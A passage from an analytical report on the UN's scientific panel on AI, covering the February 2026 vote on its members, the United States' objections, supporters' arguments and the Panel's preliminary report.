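The United States and Paraguay could not opt out by voting no, and both can still question the Co-Chairs when the Co-Chairs brief the Assembly. Two Americans joined the Panel despite their government's vote: Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado professor who studies how computers can represent the meaning of words.

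### The 72 states that did not vote

The published totals add up to 121 of the UN's 193 members, so 72 states, more than a third, did not take part. The UN's summary names only the four that voted against or abstained, and the Associated Press described the yes voters in broad terms. Neither account lists the absentees.

More than 130 UN members belong to the Group of 77 and China, so at least a dozen of the 72 absentees must have come from that bloc, even if the United States and Ukraine were the only countries outside it that voted. The true figure is probably above 50, because most countries outside the bloc are American allies or joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel, so they were likely to vote. That would mean most of the absentees belonged to a group whose speaker had just endorsed the list.

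That is one reason not to count them as opponents, though a bloc's statement does not commit each of its members. Paraguay, Tunisia and Argentina all belong to the Group of 77. Argentina had dissociated itself from all of Resolution 79/325 in August 2025, but it neither opposed the list nor abstained, so it either voted yes or did not vote.

Unpaid dues explain only a few of the absences. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the Assembly if it owes at least as much as the contributions due from it for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception if the state failed to pay for reasons beyond its control.

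Venezuela had lost its vote by early February 2026, according to a spokesperson for the Assembly's president quoted in Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). The "eight other countries" in that headline come from a letter that was then a year old. The United Nations' *Letter dated 3 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025) counted four states in arrears, and ISHR, a human-rights organisation that follows UN finances, also names four: Afghanistan, Bolivia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Venezuela. In the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses*, states agreed to let Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe vote despite their arrears.

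That leaves Venezuela and probably Afghanistan. A few more countries may have crossed the limit in January, when the UN sends out its yearly bills. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had recently paid enough to get back under it. But even if nine states had been without a vote, as in February 2025, 63 absences would remain.

Ordinary absence probably explains many of these. The table compares the appointment vote with other Assembly votes. It uses the Swiss list and, for August 2025, the UN summary of the meeting that created the Panel.

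| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States | 114 | 1 | 19 | 59 |
| 15 December 2025 | South-South cooperation | 182 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| **12 February 2026** | **Appointment of the Panel's members** | **117** | **2** | **2** | **72** |
| 10 March 2026 | International Coffee Day | 150 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
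| 10 March 2026 | International Wellness Day | 143 | 1 | 0 | 49 |
| 31 March 2026 | Review of UN mandates | 168 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| 15 April 2026 | Revised budget for political affairs | 97 | 6 | 26 | 64 |

Turnout in the Assembly varies widely. It was nearly complete in mid-December, when the Assembly voted on dozens of resolutions in one day. On 10 March, 49 states missed a vote about a wellness day, which was probably an easy decision for most governments. In August 2025, 59 states did not vote on a routine text about a regional organisation, at the same meeting where the Assembly created the Panel.

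Still, 72 absences is the highest figure in the table, and routine absence may not account for all of them. Some delegations may have stayed away or lacked instructions from their capitals because they expected the appointment to pass without a vote. Others may have preferred not to take sides against the United States in public. The totals do not show which reasons applied, because the UN does not ask absent states to give one.

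Both sides can therefore overstate the result. The 117 yes votes are a clear majority of all UN members, but it would be wrong to describe the vote as the whole world against two countries. It would also be wrong to say that 76 countries refused to support the Panel, because only four states are on record as withholding a yes vote, and only two of them gave a reason.

### Ukraine, Paraguay and Tunisia

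Unlike the United States, which objected to the Panel itself, Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one of its members. It had joined the EU's statement welcoming the appointments, and its representative repeated that support before expressing "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. The Associated Press identified him as Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in the regulation and ethics of AI.

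The Ukrainian delegate said he was concerned about a potential conflict of interest. He said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". The bank is Sberbank, in which the Russian state holds a majority stake. Neznamov works there but does not run it, so the wording in the UN's summary overstates his role.

The resolution requires candidates to disclose a tie of this kind but does not disqualify them for it. Ukraine was therefore arguing that Neznamov should not serve, even though the rules allowed him to. Ukraine did not cite Russia's invasion as a reason, according to the UN's summary, though the war makes it hard to imagine Ukraine approving any candidate Russia put forward.

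Abstaining suited Ukraine because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a yes vote would have approved Neznamov too. A no vote would have rejected 39 people Ukraine had not objected to and put it beside the United States in opposing a panel that Ukraine wanted.

Paraguay and Tunisia gave no public reasons for their votes, and neither the UN's summary nor the Associated Press reported a statement from either country. Neither had blocked Resolution 79/325 in August 2025, and neither has a national on the Panel. Paraguay may have voted no out of solidarity with the United States or because it shared the American view of the UN's role. Tunisia's abstention is even harder to interpret, since it could reflect doubts about the Panel, the list or a particular member, or the delegation may simply have had no instructions.

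## The United States' case against the Panel

When Lauren Lovelace of the US mission asked for a vote on 12 February 2026, she went well beyond the list of 40 names. She argued about what the UN is for and who should control AI. The United Nations summary and the Associated Press quote different parts of her statement, which made four main claims:

- AI governance lies outside the UN's remit. Lovelace called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate".
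- The UN should keep to its "core missions", which she listed as international peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance.
- The UN should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The United States leads in AI and means to speed up innovation.
- States should keep control of AI policy. She spoke "with sovereignty in mind" and said her government would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

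All four claims are about governing AI, whereas the Panel's job is to assess evidence, so a government could accept them and still want the UN to summarise research. The American case therefore also depends on the claim that a scientific assessment by a UN body is a form of governance or leads to it. Most of the disagreement is about that claim.

### From sponsor to opponent

In March 2024, nearly two years before the vote, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development that the United States, under President Biden, had proposed and more than 100 states had co-sponsored. Biden's Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, also chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) said the United States had turned to the Assembly "to have a truly global conversation". *Statement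 from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (2024) called the resolution a step towards "clear international norms for AI" and said "a common set of understandings" must guide all nations. Seventeen months after the 2024 resolution, American diplomats objected to the paragraph of Resolution 79/325 that asks governments to agree on "common understandings".

President Trump's administration set out the opposite view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the administration's complaint in the plan that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. The administration also backed "likeminded nations working together" on AI that reflects "our shared values". NBC News'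 *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes a State Department spokesperson repeating that sentence in September 2025, and Lovelace used it again in February. Much of her statement was therefore existing policy, which the administration would probably have applied to any new UN body on AI, whoever sat on it.

The United States put its case most bluntly on 24 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke to the Security Council. He said the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He also dismissed existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation", CSIS reported, although other governments had repeatedly raised it as a concern. Outside government, Lexington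 Institute's *Kratsios On AI* approvingly summarised the speech as a notice that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

Trump had sounded more open to a UN role a day earlier, when he told the General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and that he hoped the UN could "play a constructive role". His remarks are compatible with the core-missions argument, since biological weapons are a matter of peace and security, but they show that the administration had not ruled out every UN activity involving AI.

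The US position then hardened. The United States (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" in a statement on AI and international security on 27 October 2025. At the end of December, the US mission published a paper on its positions at the UN. *US Mission to the UN Takes Aim at Human Rights, Gender, Disarmament* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the mission's paper denied that any international body could impose "centralised mandates or global governance regimes" that constrain AI. Acheson is a disarmament campaigner and a fierce critic of the administration.

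In early January 2026 the administration announced that it was withdrawing from 66 international organisations and UN initiatives. The list included the IPCC, the climate body that the UN's advisers had cited as a precedent for the AI Panel. The United States could not withdraw from the AI Panel, because states do not belong to it, so the nearest equivalent was to vote against its members.

### What "as currently constituted" could mean

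Lovelace objected to the establishment of the Panel "as currently constituted", a phrase that implies her government might accept a different one. She may have meant the 40 members, since she also complained about the "non-transparent way" the UN had picked them. She may have meant the Panel's place inside the UN, in which case the US might accept a similar group run by like-minded governments. Or the phrase may have been ordinary diplomatic caution, meant to keep options open.

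The rest of her statement suggests that her main objection was to the UN's involvement. If AI lies outside the UN's mandate, changing the Panel's members would not resolve that objection. Neither the UN's summary nor the Associated Press reports that she asked for any reform. Her complaint about how the members were selected has some substance, because the UN has published little about the process. But a government that objected only to the selection could have abstained, as Ukraine did over the Russian member.

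The phrase also does not fit well with the decision by American diplomats in August 2025 to let the resolution creating the Panel pass. Over the next six months, the Panel's size, mandate and place in the UN stayed the same, and the only addition was the names of its members.

The United States had also made this argument before. At that same August meeting, its delegation said the text on the Commonwealth of Independent States distracted the UN from its core mission of peace and security, the United Nations reported. The delegation did not use the argument against the Panel until February. The administration's growing hostility to UN bodies, visible in the January withdrawals, probably explains the change better than anything about the Panel itself.

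### Whether AI is the UN's business

The charge of overreach is legally weak. Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, and Article 13 requires it to "initiate studies" that promote cooperation in economic, social, cultural, educational and health fields. A survey of AI research easily fits that description. The Assembly created a similar body, the scientific committee on atomic radiation, in 1955. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but publishing a report does not force a state to do anything.

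The objection makes more sense as a political one, since an organisation can have the right to take up a subject and still be the wrong place for it. Lovelace's list of the UN's core missions leaves out development. Article 55 of the Charter commits the UN to promoting "economic and social progress and development", and most member states regard development as one of its central tasks, but the Trump administration does not. Acheson reports that the December paper denied the existence of a "right to development" and described the Sustainable Development Goals as a threat to sovereignty. The Group of 77 and China wants the Panel largely for the sake of development, so its disagreement with the United States over the Panel is partly about what the UN should do.

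AI is hard to exclude from the list, even with development removed. Lovelace included human rights, and one of the Panel's seven working groups covers human rights, information and democracy. The Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security, has debated AI more than once, and the UN's published aims for one debate included considering the Council's own role.

The United States has also accepted UN work on a related technology. In an *Explanation of vote* from the Assembly session that began in September 2025, American diplomats said they were "pleased to join consensus" on a resolution about the security of information and communications technology. They insisted only that the new UN mechanism on the subject not add "exorbitant costs".

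A panel limited to Lovelace's core missions could study military AI, which Resolution 79/325 bars the present Panel from studying, and would drop most of the work on jobs, agriculture and education.

### The route from evidence to rules

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, which answers the charge that the UN is trying to regulate AI. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio told the Assembly on 19 June 2026 that the Panel does not even produce recommendations, because it would then be "very quickly politicized". He said the Panel supplies evidence, and governments bring their own values and preferences to the Dialogue.

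The stronger American reply is that assessments shape the rules that governments write later. The Panel chooses which risks to emphasise and how confidently to describe them. It presents its findings at the Dialogue, which the UN's August 2025 summary described as a place for "consensus-building with the aim of strengthening global AI governance". In 2027 governments will try to agree on common understandings. A national regulator could then cite those understandings or the Panel's findings to justify rules for American companies that sell in its market, and the United States would have no vote on those rules.

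American officials already complain about foreign rules of this kind. In April 2026, Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, told an audience in Brussels that EU regulations were pushing American companies out, Nextgov reported.

Some governments at the June meeting also wanted a lot from the Panel. The Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". China, speaking for itself, hoped the recommendations would be "practical, effective, and actionable". Kenya and the Philippines looked forward to recommendations too, even after Bengio had explained there would be none. The EU and the United Kingdom asked how the Panel would stay within its mandate when telling governments that its findings pointed to a need for action.

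Ressa herself did not always keep the Panel's work separate from policy. She told delegates that policy was their job, then added "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies" that keep people safer. She also urged them to have the courage to act.

Journalists have also confused the two roles. Before the Panel had held its first meeting, Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, wrote in a report from India's AI summit in February 2026 that the Panel was "calling for a global AI governance framework".

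But other delegations resisted this pressure. India told the Panel to avoid "policy prescription" and to give AI's opportunities as much attention as its risks. Switzerland said that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's role. South Korea wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven" and asked for a clear account of where global governance was needed at all. All three governments supported the Panel while raising concerns close to those of the United States.

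The American reply is therefore plausible but incomplete. Governments decide whether to take each step after publication, and they could also base rules on university research or AI companies' own safety reports. Evidence can also weaken the case for a rule. A finding that a feared harm is rare, or that a required test does not work, would help a company that opposes the regulation.

To show that the Panel will "stifle" AI, the United States would need to show that the Panel's assessments are likely to exaggerate risks, or that governments will use them selectively. Lovelace made neither argument in the reported remarks. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, makes the opposite claim, that governance led by science can be "an accelerator of opportunities" (Cheney, 2026, *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*). He was speaking less than two weeks after the vote, and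 his claim, like Lovelace's, was a prediction.

### Sovereignty and authoritarian influence

The Panel takes no sovereignty from anyone in the strict sense, since any state, including the United States, can ignore its reports. Lovelace was presumably worried about less direct threats to sovereignty, such as political pressure on American policy or a gradual transfer of authority.

Many of the Panel's supporters value sovereignty as highly as the United States does. In June the Arab Group insisted on each state's "sovereign right" to set its own AI policies, and Iran asked AI companies to respect national laws and sovereignty. These governments worry more about depending on foreign technology than about a UN report.

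American practice also complicates the argument. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain an American licence before exporting advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The rule was meant to keep China and other adversaries from using American-designed processors abroad, but it reaches further into other countries' AI industries than anything the Panel can do.

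The warning about authoritarian regimes applies less well to the Panel than to some other UN bodies. Two of the Panel's 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian. Bengio told the Assembly that any member could state a disagreement at the end of the report but could not veto the majority's view. These three members might still soften a sentence while the Panel seeks consensus, but they could not control the text.

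China has more influence in negotiations between governments, such as those over common understandings in 2027, because it often works with a bloc of more than 130 countries. The AI Action Plan listed countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a goal. Yet CSIS concluded from Kratsios's speech that the administration wanted to minimise the role of such bodies rather than lead them.

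That strategy works only if the bodies weaken without American support. If they carry on, China faces one fewer opponent in them. No American delegate spoke at the June meeting, where China's representative called for the open sourcing of AI technology and warned against an "AI Iron curtain", an apparent reference to American restrictions.

### The American Enterprise Institute's doubts

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, raised more practical objections in October 2025, while the UN was still collecting applications. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) focuses on whether the new bodies can achieve much, rather than on Lovelace's question of whether the UN should be involved.

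AEI first argued that consensus-based institutions made up of states are too slow for AI and unlikely to respond well to a sudden crisis. This is a better criticism of the Dialogue, which meets for at most two days a year, than of the Panel, whose members do not represent states and can publish a brief whenever they choose. Speed is still a problem for the Panel. In June the EU asked what the Panel would do between annual reports, given how fast capabilities were changing. Bengio acknowledged an "evidence gap": researchers need months or years to measure AI's effects, and companies release the technology without waiting for the results.

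It next argued that the UN cannot enforce its resolutions, which would be "effectively impotent" if a major AI power such as the United States or China refused to take part. This is hard to reconcile with Lovelace's warning, because a UN too weak to make anyone comply can hardly stifle an industry by its own authority. The two criticisms are consistent only if the danger comes from other governments' laws, as in the stronger American reply.

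AEI also questioned the Panel's funding. It noted that "producing reports isn't cheap", that the UN depends heavily on American funding, and that Washington was reassessing its support for all international organisations. It feared that experts in poorer countries would lack the resources to take part, which would lower the quality of the research. Bengio's appeal for money and the small number of members who work in Africa partly support these doubts. But the UN had plenty of candidates, and the Panel delivered its first report on time.

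Finally, AEI questioned the UN's purpose, asking whether it wanted the best possible research on making AI safe, transparent and trustworthy, or wanted to spread AI's benefits in line with its development goals. AEI said it was "somewhat naive" to expect rules about a means of production to also deliver fair outcomes for consumers. For instance, requiring developers to test their models does not help a poor country afford them.

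That is a fair criticism of a single set of rules with two aims, but the Panel does not write rules. Researchers can study how AI affects jobs in Bangladesh just as they can study whether a safety test works. AEI's point is stronger when applied to the Panel's limited time. In June the Group of 77 and China asked how to put "innovative financing options" into practice and how to remove barriers created by intellectual property. Such questions depend largely on what rich countries and companies are willing to give up, so 40 unpaid experts could spend a lot of time on them without settling anything.

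AEI nevertheless gave the UN some credit for achieving imperfect cooperation, which it considered "better than no cooperation", and said it was too early to judge the results. Its arguments justify low expectations of the Panel, and perhaps a small budget, but not a vote against it.

### Washington's position since the vote

The United States restated its opposition to international AI rules at the India summit, the week after the vote. It could have questioned the Panel directly on 19 June, when the Co-Chairs briefed the Assembly. Thirty-five delegations spoke, including Russia, China, Iran and the Holy See, but the United States did not.

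At an event held that same month by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Helberg said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", Nextgov reported. But he also saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries to identify "real-world harms", and mentioned cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

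The Panel works on some of the same harms, so its evidence could help the cooperation Helberg described. But he spoke of coordinating with "partners", which suggests that Washington would prefer to choose the participants. The United States has shown little public sign of engaging with the Panel's preliminary report since July. Its reported statements on international AI policy have been about regulation and new institutions in general.

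In September, ahead of the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December, a White House official said that Washington would urge members of the group of large economies not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). The request did not strictly apply to the Panel, which already existed and oversees nothing, but the administration was now trying to persuade other governments as well as voting no itself.

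At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, Trump told leaders that AI, which he calls "super intelligence" or "SI", was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the same quotation and credits it to White House pool reports.

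Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has another version of the sentence, in which Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" rather than "robust" regulation. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) is closer to this version. Opposition to "robust" regulation would also cover domestic laws, while "globalist" regulation would mean rules from international bodies. Under either wording, Trump rejected controls on AI, which the Panel has no power to impose, and left room for the limited cooperation on specific harms that Helberg had described in June.

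## The supporters' case for the Panel

The 117 governments that voted for the Panel's members in February 2026 had no common answer to the American objections, because they wanted different things from the Panel. Most let a bloc speak for them, so the blocs' views are easier to find than those of individual governments. Guterres, who had no vote, made the broadest case for the Panel.

### Guterres's argument: the same evidence for every government

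Guterres's case for the Panel is that governments must decide whether to buy AI systems, regulate them or allow them in schools and hospitals, but few can test the most advanced ones. The rest rely on what the developers tell them, or on the judgement of a few rich states that employ their own specialists, and both have interests at stake. An independent group of scientists could give every government the same account of the evidence and so enable all states "to engage on an equal footing", as Guterres put it on the day of the vote. A week earlier he had called for a scientific body that "doesn't serve the interests of any country", according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

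The evidence for the problem is good. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the Panel concluded that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. According to the United Nations transcript of the Assembly's June meeting with the Co-Chairs, Morocco's delegate said governments had so far got their knowledge of AI from the companies creating it. Uganda's delegate said developing countries lacked the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems.

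Rich countries have gaps in their knowledge too. When the Panel first met in March, Guterres told its members that no country or company could see the full picture alone, according to Digital Watch's *UN warns of urgency in shaping responsible AI governance*. An American laboratory may know its own model well and still know little about how Indian teenagers use it. At a session in New Delhi on 20 February, Panel member Balaraman Ravindran complained that accounts of AI's social effects were "coming to us from the west" and asked what was happening in India, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026).

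At the same session Guterres argued that shared evidence would also be good for business. Without it, he said, regions would adopt incompatible rules and technical standards, which would raise costs and weaken safety. If countries agreed on how to test systems and measure risk, a start-up in New Delhi could sell its product abroad using test results that other governments already accepted. Brazil said much the same in June, calling compatible technical standards "an economic necessity for developing nations". This is a reasonable reply to the American fear that the UN will stifle AI, but the Panel can only report which tests work, and governments and standards bodies would have to adopt them.

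However, "equal footing" overstates the benefit. A government without its own testing institute has to trust findings that a government with one can check. The Panel also cannot free anyone entirely from dependence on companies, because it reviews existing research. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. A small country still benefits from having 40 scientists, most of whom do not work for those developers, sift the evidence first.

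Guterres has also used the Panel's work to argue for action as well as evidence. According to UN News (2026), he said at the launch of the preliminary report that the more AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome. He told governments "do not wait". This was his own opinion and the Panel did not write it, but remarks like this make it easier for American officials to treat the Panel as a first step towards global regulation.

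### The Group of 77 and China: a say in the rules and help with the technology

Developing countries wanted more than information. In a statement on the day of the vote, the Group of 77 called for international frameworks that guarantee "the full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance. It also wanted the Panel's guidance to help these countries achieve "technological autonomy", meaning less dependence on systems that others own and control.

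There is a strong case for giving developing countries a say in the rules for AI. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the Panel's preliminary report, but people everywhere use them. If only the countries that build AI write the rules, those rules are likely to suit the builders. For example, a developer loses little business if its model works badly in Amharic or Nepali, but the flaw is a serious problem for a government that wants to use the model in clinics. Developing countries have good reason to want AI discussed at the UN, because they hold a majority in the General Assembly and have almost no influence in the AI industry.

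The bloc's other priority was capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, money and equipment to do something themselves. The bloc asked for affordable finance, technology transfer, access to data and more cooperation among developing countries. The Panel can supply none of these, but it can document what is missing and which programmes have worked. That would help poorer governments argue for money from other sources.

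The bloc described the Panel's job slightly more broadly than the Assembly had. It wanted assessments of AI's "governance" and impartial "advice" on fair access, neither of which is in the Panel's mandate. This may be loose drafting, but developing countries had also wanted a link between governments and the Panel, and the statement suggests that many still hope for a body that will help them make policy.

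China put capacity-building first. On the day of the vote, its representative asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", according to the United Nations summary. The representative also asked that the Panel's working methods, as well as its reports, reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. In June, China asked the Panel to identify good examples of international cooperation that developing countries could follow.

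These requests fit a wider Chinese campaign at the UN. In early May, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, linked AI to the UN's development goals at a meeting of a group of states that promotes capacity-building (Fu, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). Chen Jiachang, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told another UN meeting that week that China was promoting governance of AI "within the UN framework" and taking an open-source approach to it, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026).

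China negotiates alongside developing countries but is one of the two leading AI powers. Programmes that spread open-source models and training would help poorer countries, and they would probably also spread Chinese technology. But a country that adopted Chinese models instead of American ones would not gain much autonomy.

Iran put more emphasis on power and accountability. Its representative said in February that the "voice of developing countries must be heard". In June, he or she asked how those countries could become "equal partners" in shaping AI's rules instead of recipients of the technology. Iran also wanted developers to answer for harmful bias and to respect cultural and religious diversity.

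### The European Union and the United Kingdom: excellence and independence

European governments said more about how the Panel should work than about what it should study. Speaking for the EU and its partners after the vote, Cyprus called on the Panel's members to uphold "scientific excellence and independence", which it said would be essential to the Panel's legitimacy. Governments can ignore the Panel's reports, so its influence depends on its credibility. A government that suspects a rival state or a company of shaping a finding has an easy excuse to ignore it. Independence is also the best answer to the American warning about authoritarian influence, because authoritarian governments could not steer an independent panel.

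The United Kingdom applied this principle when it asked the members to agree on and publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. Readers need to know who drafts a report and who decides whether a company's test of its own model counts as evidence. If six of the 40 members reject a finding, readers also need to know whether those six could publish their dissent.

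The British already had a model in the separate assessment that Bengio chairs. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* describes that assessment's published procedures, under which the authors should acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

In June the UK asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and how members had shared the drafting with non-members. The *EU Statement* (2026) asked what would keep members' employers and other affiliated organisations out of the Panel's internal deliberations, and how scientific disagreements would appear in the report. Ressa replied that any member could challenge wording, add evidence or register an objection, and that "dissent stays visible" in this process. Bengio said nobody had needed to use the right to record a disagreement at the end of the report.

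The published report contains a short statement that it represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. The statement is honest, but it doesn't show readers which points the members disputed or how seriously. On 8 July, almost five months after the British request, Tucker and colleagues were still calling on the Panel to publish its method, including what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views. The members had little time before their first deadline, but that excuse will be weaker for the 2027 report.

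### Where these aims conflict

A week before the vote, diplomats and experts met in New York to discuss the year ahead. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), governments made clear that they did not want to choose between innovation and safety, or between development and human rights. The Panel's forty unpaid members, who write one report a year, have to choose what to study and whom to ask, even if the governments' position is easy to defend politically.

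In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested separating representation from expertise, with a council of 40 member states to provide political legitimacy and a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, supported by four working groups. States instead created a single panel that must be both representative and expert, so every seat that goes to one region or discipline is unavailable to another specialist.

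Supporters reply that a more varied panel is a better scientific panel. Mexico welcomed the "diversity of levels of technological development" among the members, and the United Nations University (2025) recommended that such bodies draw on social science and local knowledge. Participants at the New York meeting heard that only about 2% of AI research comes from Africa and that systems trained in rich countries can perform poorly in other settings. A researcher who has watched such a system fail in a Ugandan clinic has knowledge that most specialists in California lack. This reply is convincing for AI's effects on societies but weaker for technical questions about the newest models, which relatively few people anywhere have studied closely.

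The EU and the UK want the Panel to be both excellent and independent, but they cannot have the maximum of each. Many of the people who know AI best work for AI companies or take money from them. Industry funds much of AI research, as Oweke notes, so a panel with no industry ties would lose some of these experts.

Morocco asked the Panel in June to explain what AI does for development "and not just the ensuing risks". France urged the members not to be afraid of "sounding the warning bell". The EU alone suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity, malicious use, education and AI's contribution to development.

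Bengio's remarks in June suggest why poorer countries should care about the most advanced AI systems. He said these systems now let non-experts launch cyberattacks, potentially against software used around the world. Such attacks can harm even a country that has never built a large model. This answers the objection that such risks concern only rich countries, but it does not help a government that wants to know whether an AI tool will raise its farmers' yields. Studying the risks of advanced systems also leaves the Panel less time for such questions.

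Even "capacity-building", which almost every delegation supports, means different things to different delegations. The UK wanted it to focus on scientific expertise, ways of evaluating AI and shared tools "rather than infrastructure alone". The Group of 77 and China asked about access to infrastructure, finance and technology transfer, which cost far more.

The Panel's supporters have different priorities on rights and sovereignty. The EU wants AI to respect human rights and "democratic principles", Iran wants it to respect national laws, and the Arab Group asked for attention to each state's "cultural specificities". These positions can coexist in general statements, but they would be harder to reconcile if the Panel published a thematic brief on a subject such as AI surveillance of protesters, which might well describe the conduct of some supporting governments.

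### Whether shared evidence produces agreement

All these supporters assume that shared facts will make cooperation easier. But governments may disagree about AI mainly because their interests and values differ. The United States, which has better access to the evidence than almost anyone, voted no. Researchers may also agree on less than supporters hope. Bengio told the New Delhi session that AI researchers, perhaps unlike climate scientists, do not always agree on what to expect or how to interpret existing studies.

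Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, replied at the same session that people often disagree about a solution because "they don't have a common understanding of the problem". As an example, Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, said that governments might consider a universal basic income if AI is going to eliminate jobs, but should pay for training if it is going to change them. Two ministers who disagree about these policies may believe different forecasts, and better evidence could bring them closer together, though it would not settle who should pay.

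Ressa made a bolder claim in June, that if scientists could stay united across national divides, "then governance can too". This does not follow, because the Panel's members were not defending national interests, and they agreed partly by leaving out recommendations, on which governments' interests conflict.

Governments can use the same evidence without adopting the same policy, so the supporters' case does not depend on Ressa's claim. Soumya Swaminathan, a former chief scientist of the World Health Organization, said in New Delhi that some of the organization's advice during the Covid-19 pandemic suited rich countries but did not work in poor ones. A government that understands the evidence can explain why a rule written for Europe would fail at home, and propose a different one.

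## What the Panel has published and how it was received

By the end of September 2026, the Panel had published two texts: a preliminary report of 1 July that surveys the whole field, and a shorter thematic brief of 21 September about a single incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | First meeting, online |
| 22 April 2026 | Three-day meeting opens in Madrid |
| 19 June 2026 | Co-Chairs brief the General Assembly |
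| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, in Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | First thematic brief |
| May 2027 | First full annual report due, for the second Global Dialogue in New York |

Before the report came out, the members met in person only in Madrid and held more than 60 meetings online. Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, opened the Madrid meeting in the lower house of parliament and called for AI "governed by common rules for all", according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). The Panel itself is not allowed to recommend rules.

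### Why the Panel called its report preliminary

The Panel had to publish before the Geneva Dialogue. At the launch, Ressa told reporters that the members had written the report in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May, according to a UN transcript. Bengio had warned the Assembly in June that the schedule ruled out a comprehensive report, according to the UN transcript of that meeting. On its *Preliminary Report* web page, which presents the July text, the Panel promises to consult the scientific community further before the 2027 report.

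Three people from the United Nations University edited the text and helped the Panel's members draft it, and nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs. The drafting staff answered to the Panel on content, according to the United Nations report. The report describes exchanges among the members during the process but mentions no outside peer review. The Panel called the text a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that most outside scrutiny would follow publication.

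The Panel weighed other people's research but did not repeat their tests, so Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, went too far when he called the realities in the report "independently verified" in a UN announcement.

A reviewer would probably have caught some small errors. In the summary, the Panel says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the chapter on the economy it gives the year as 1940 and applies the figure only to the United States. The Panel also reports a "1,000% surge" in security fixes for the Firefox browser, but by its own numbers the fixes rose by at least 1,300%, from 20–30 a month to 423. Neither error changes an important conclusion, but governments may well quote such figures.

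### How fast AI is improving

The Panel sorted its findings into seven domains, one for each working group. The first, on AI science, has the most striking numbers. Many come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

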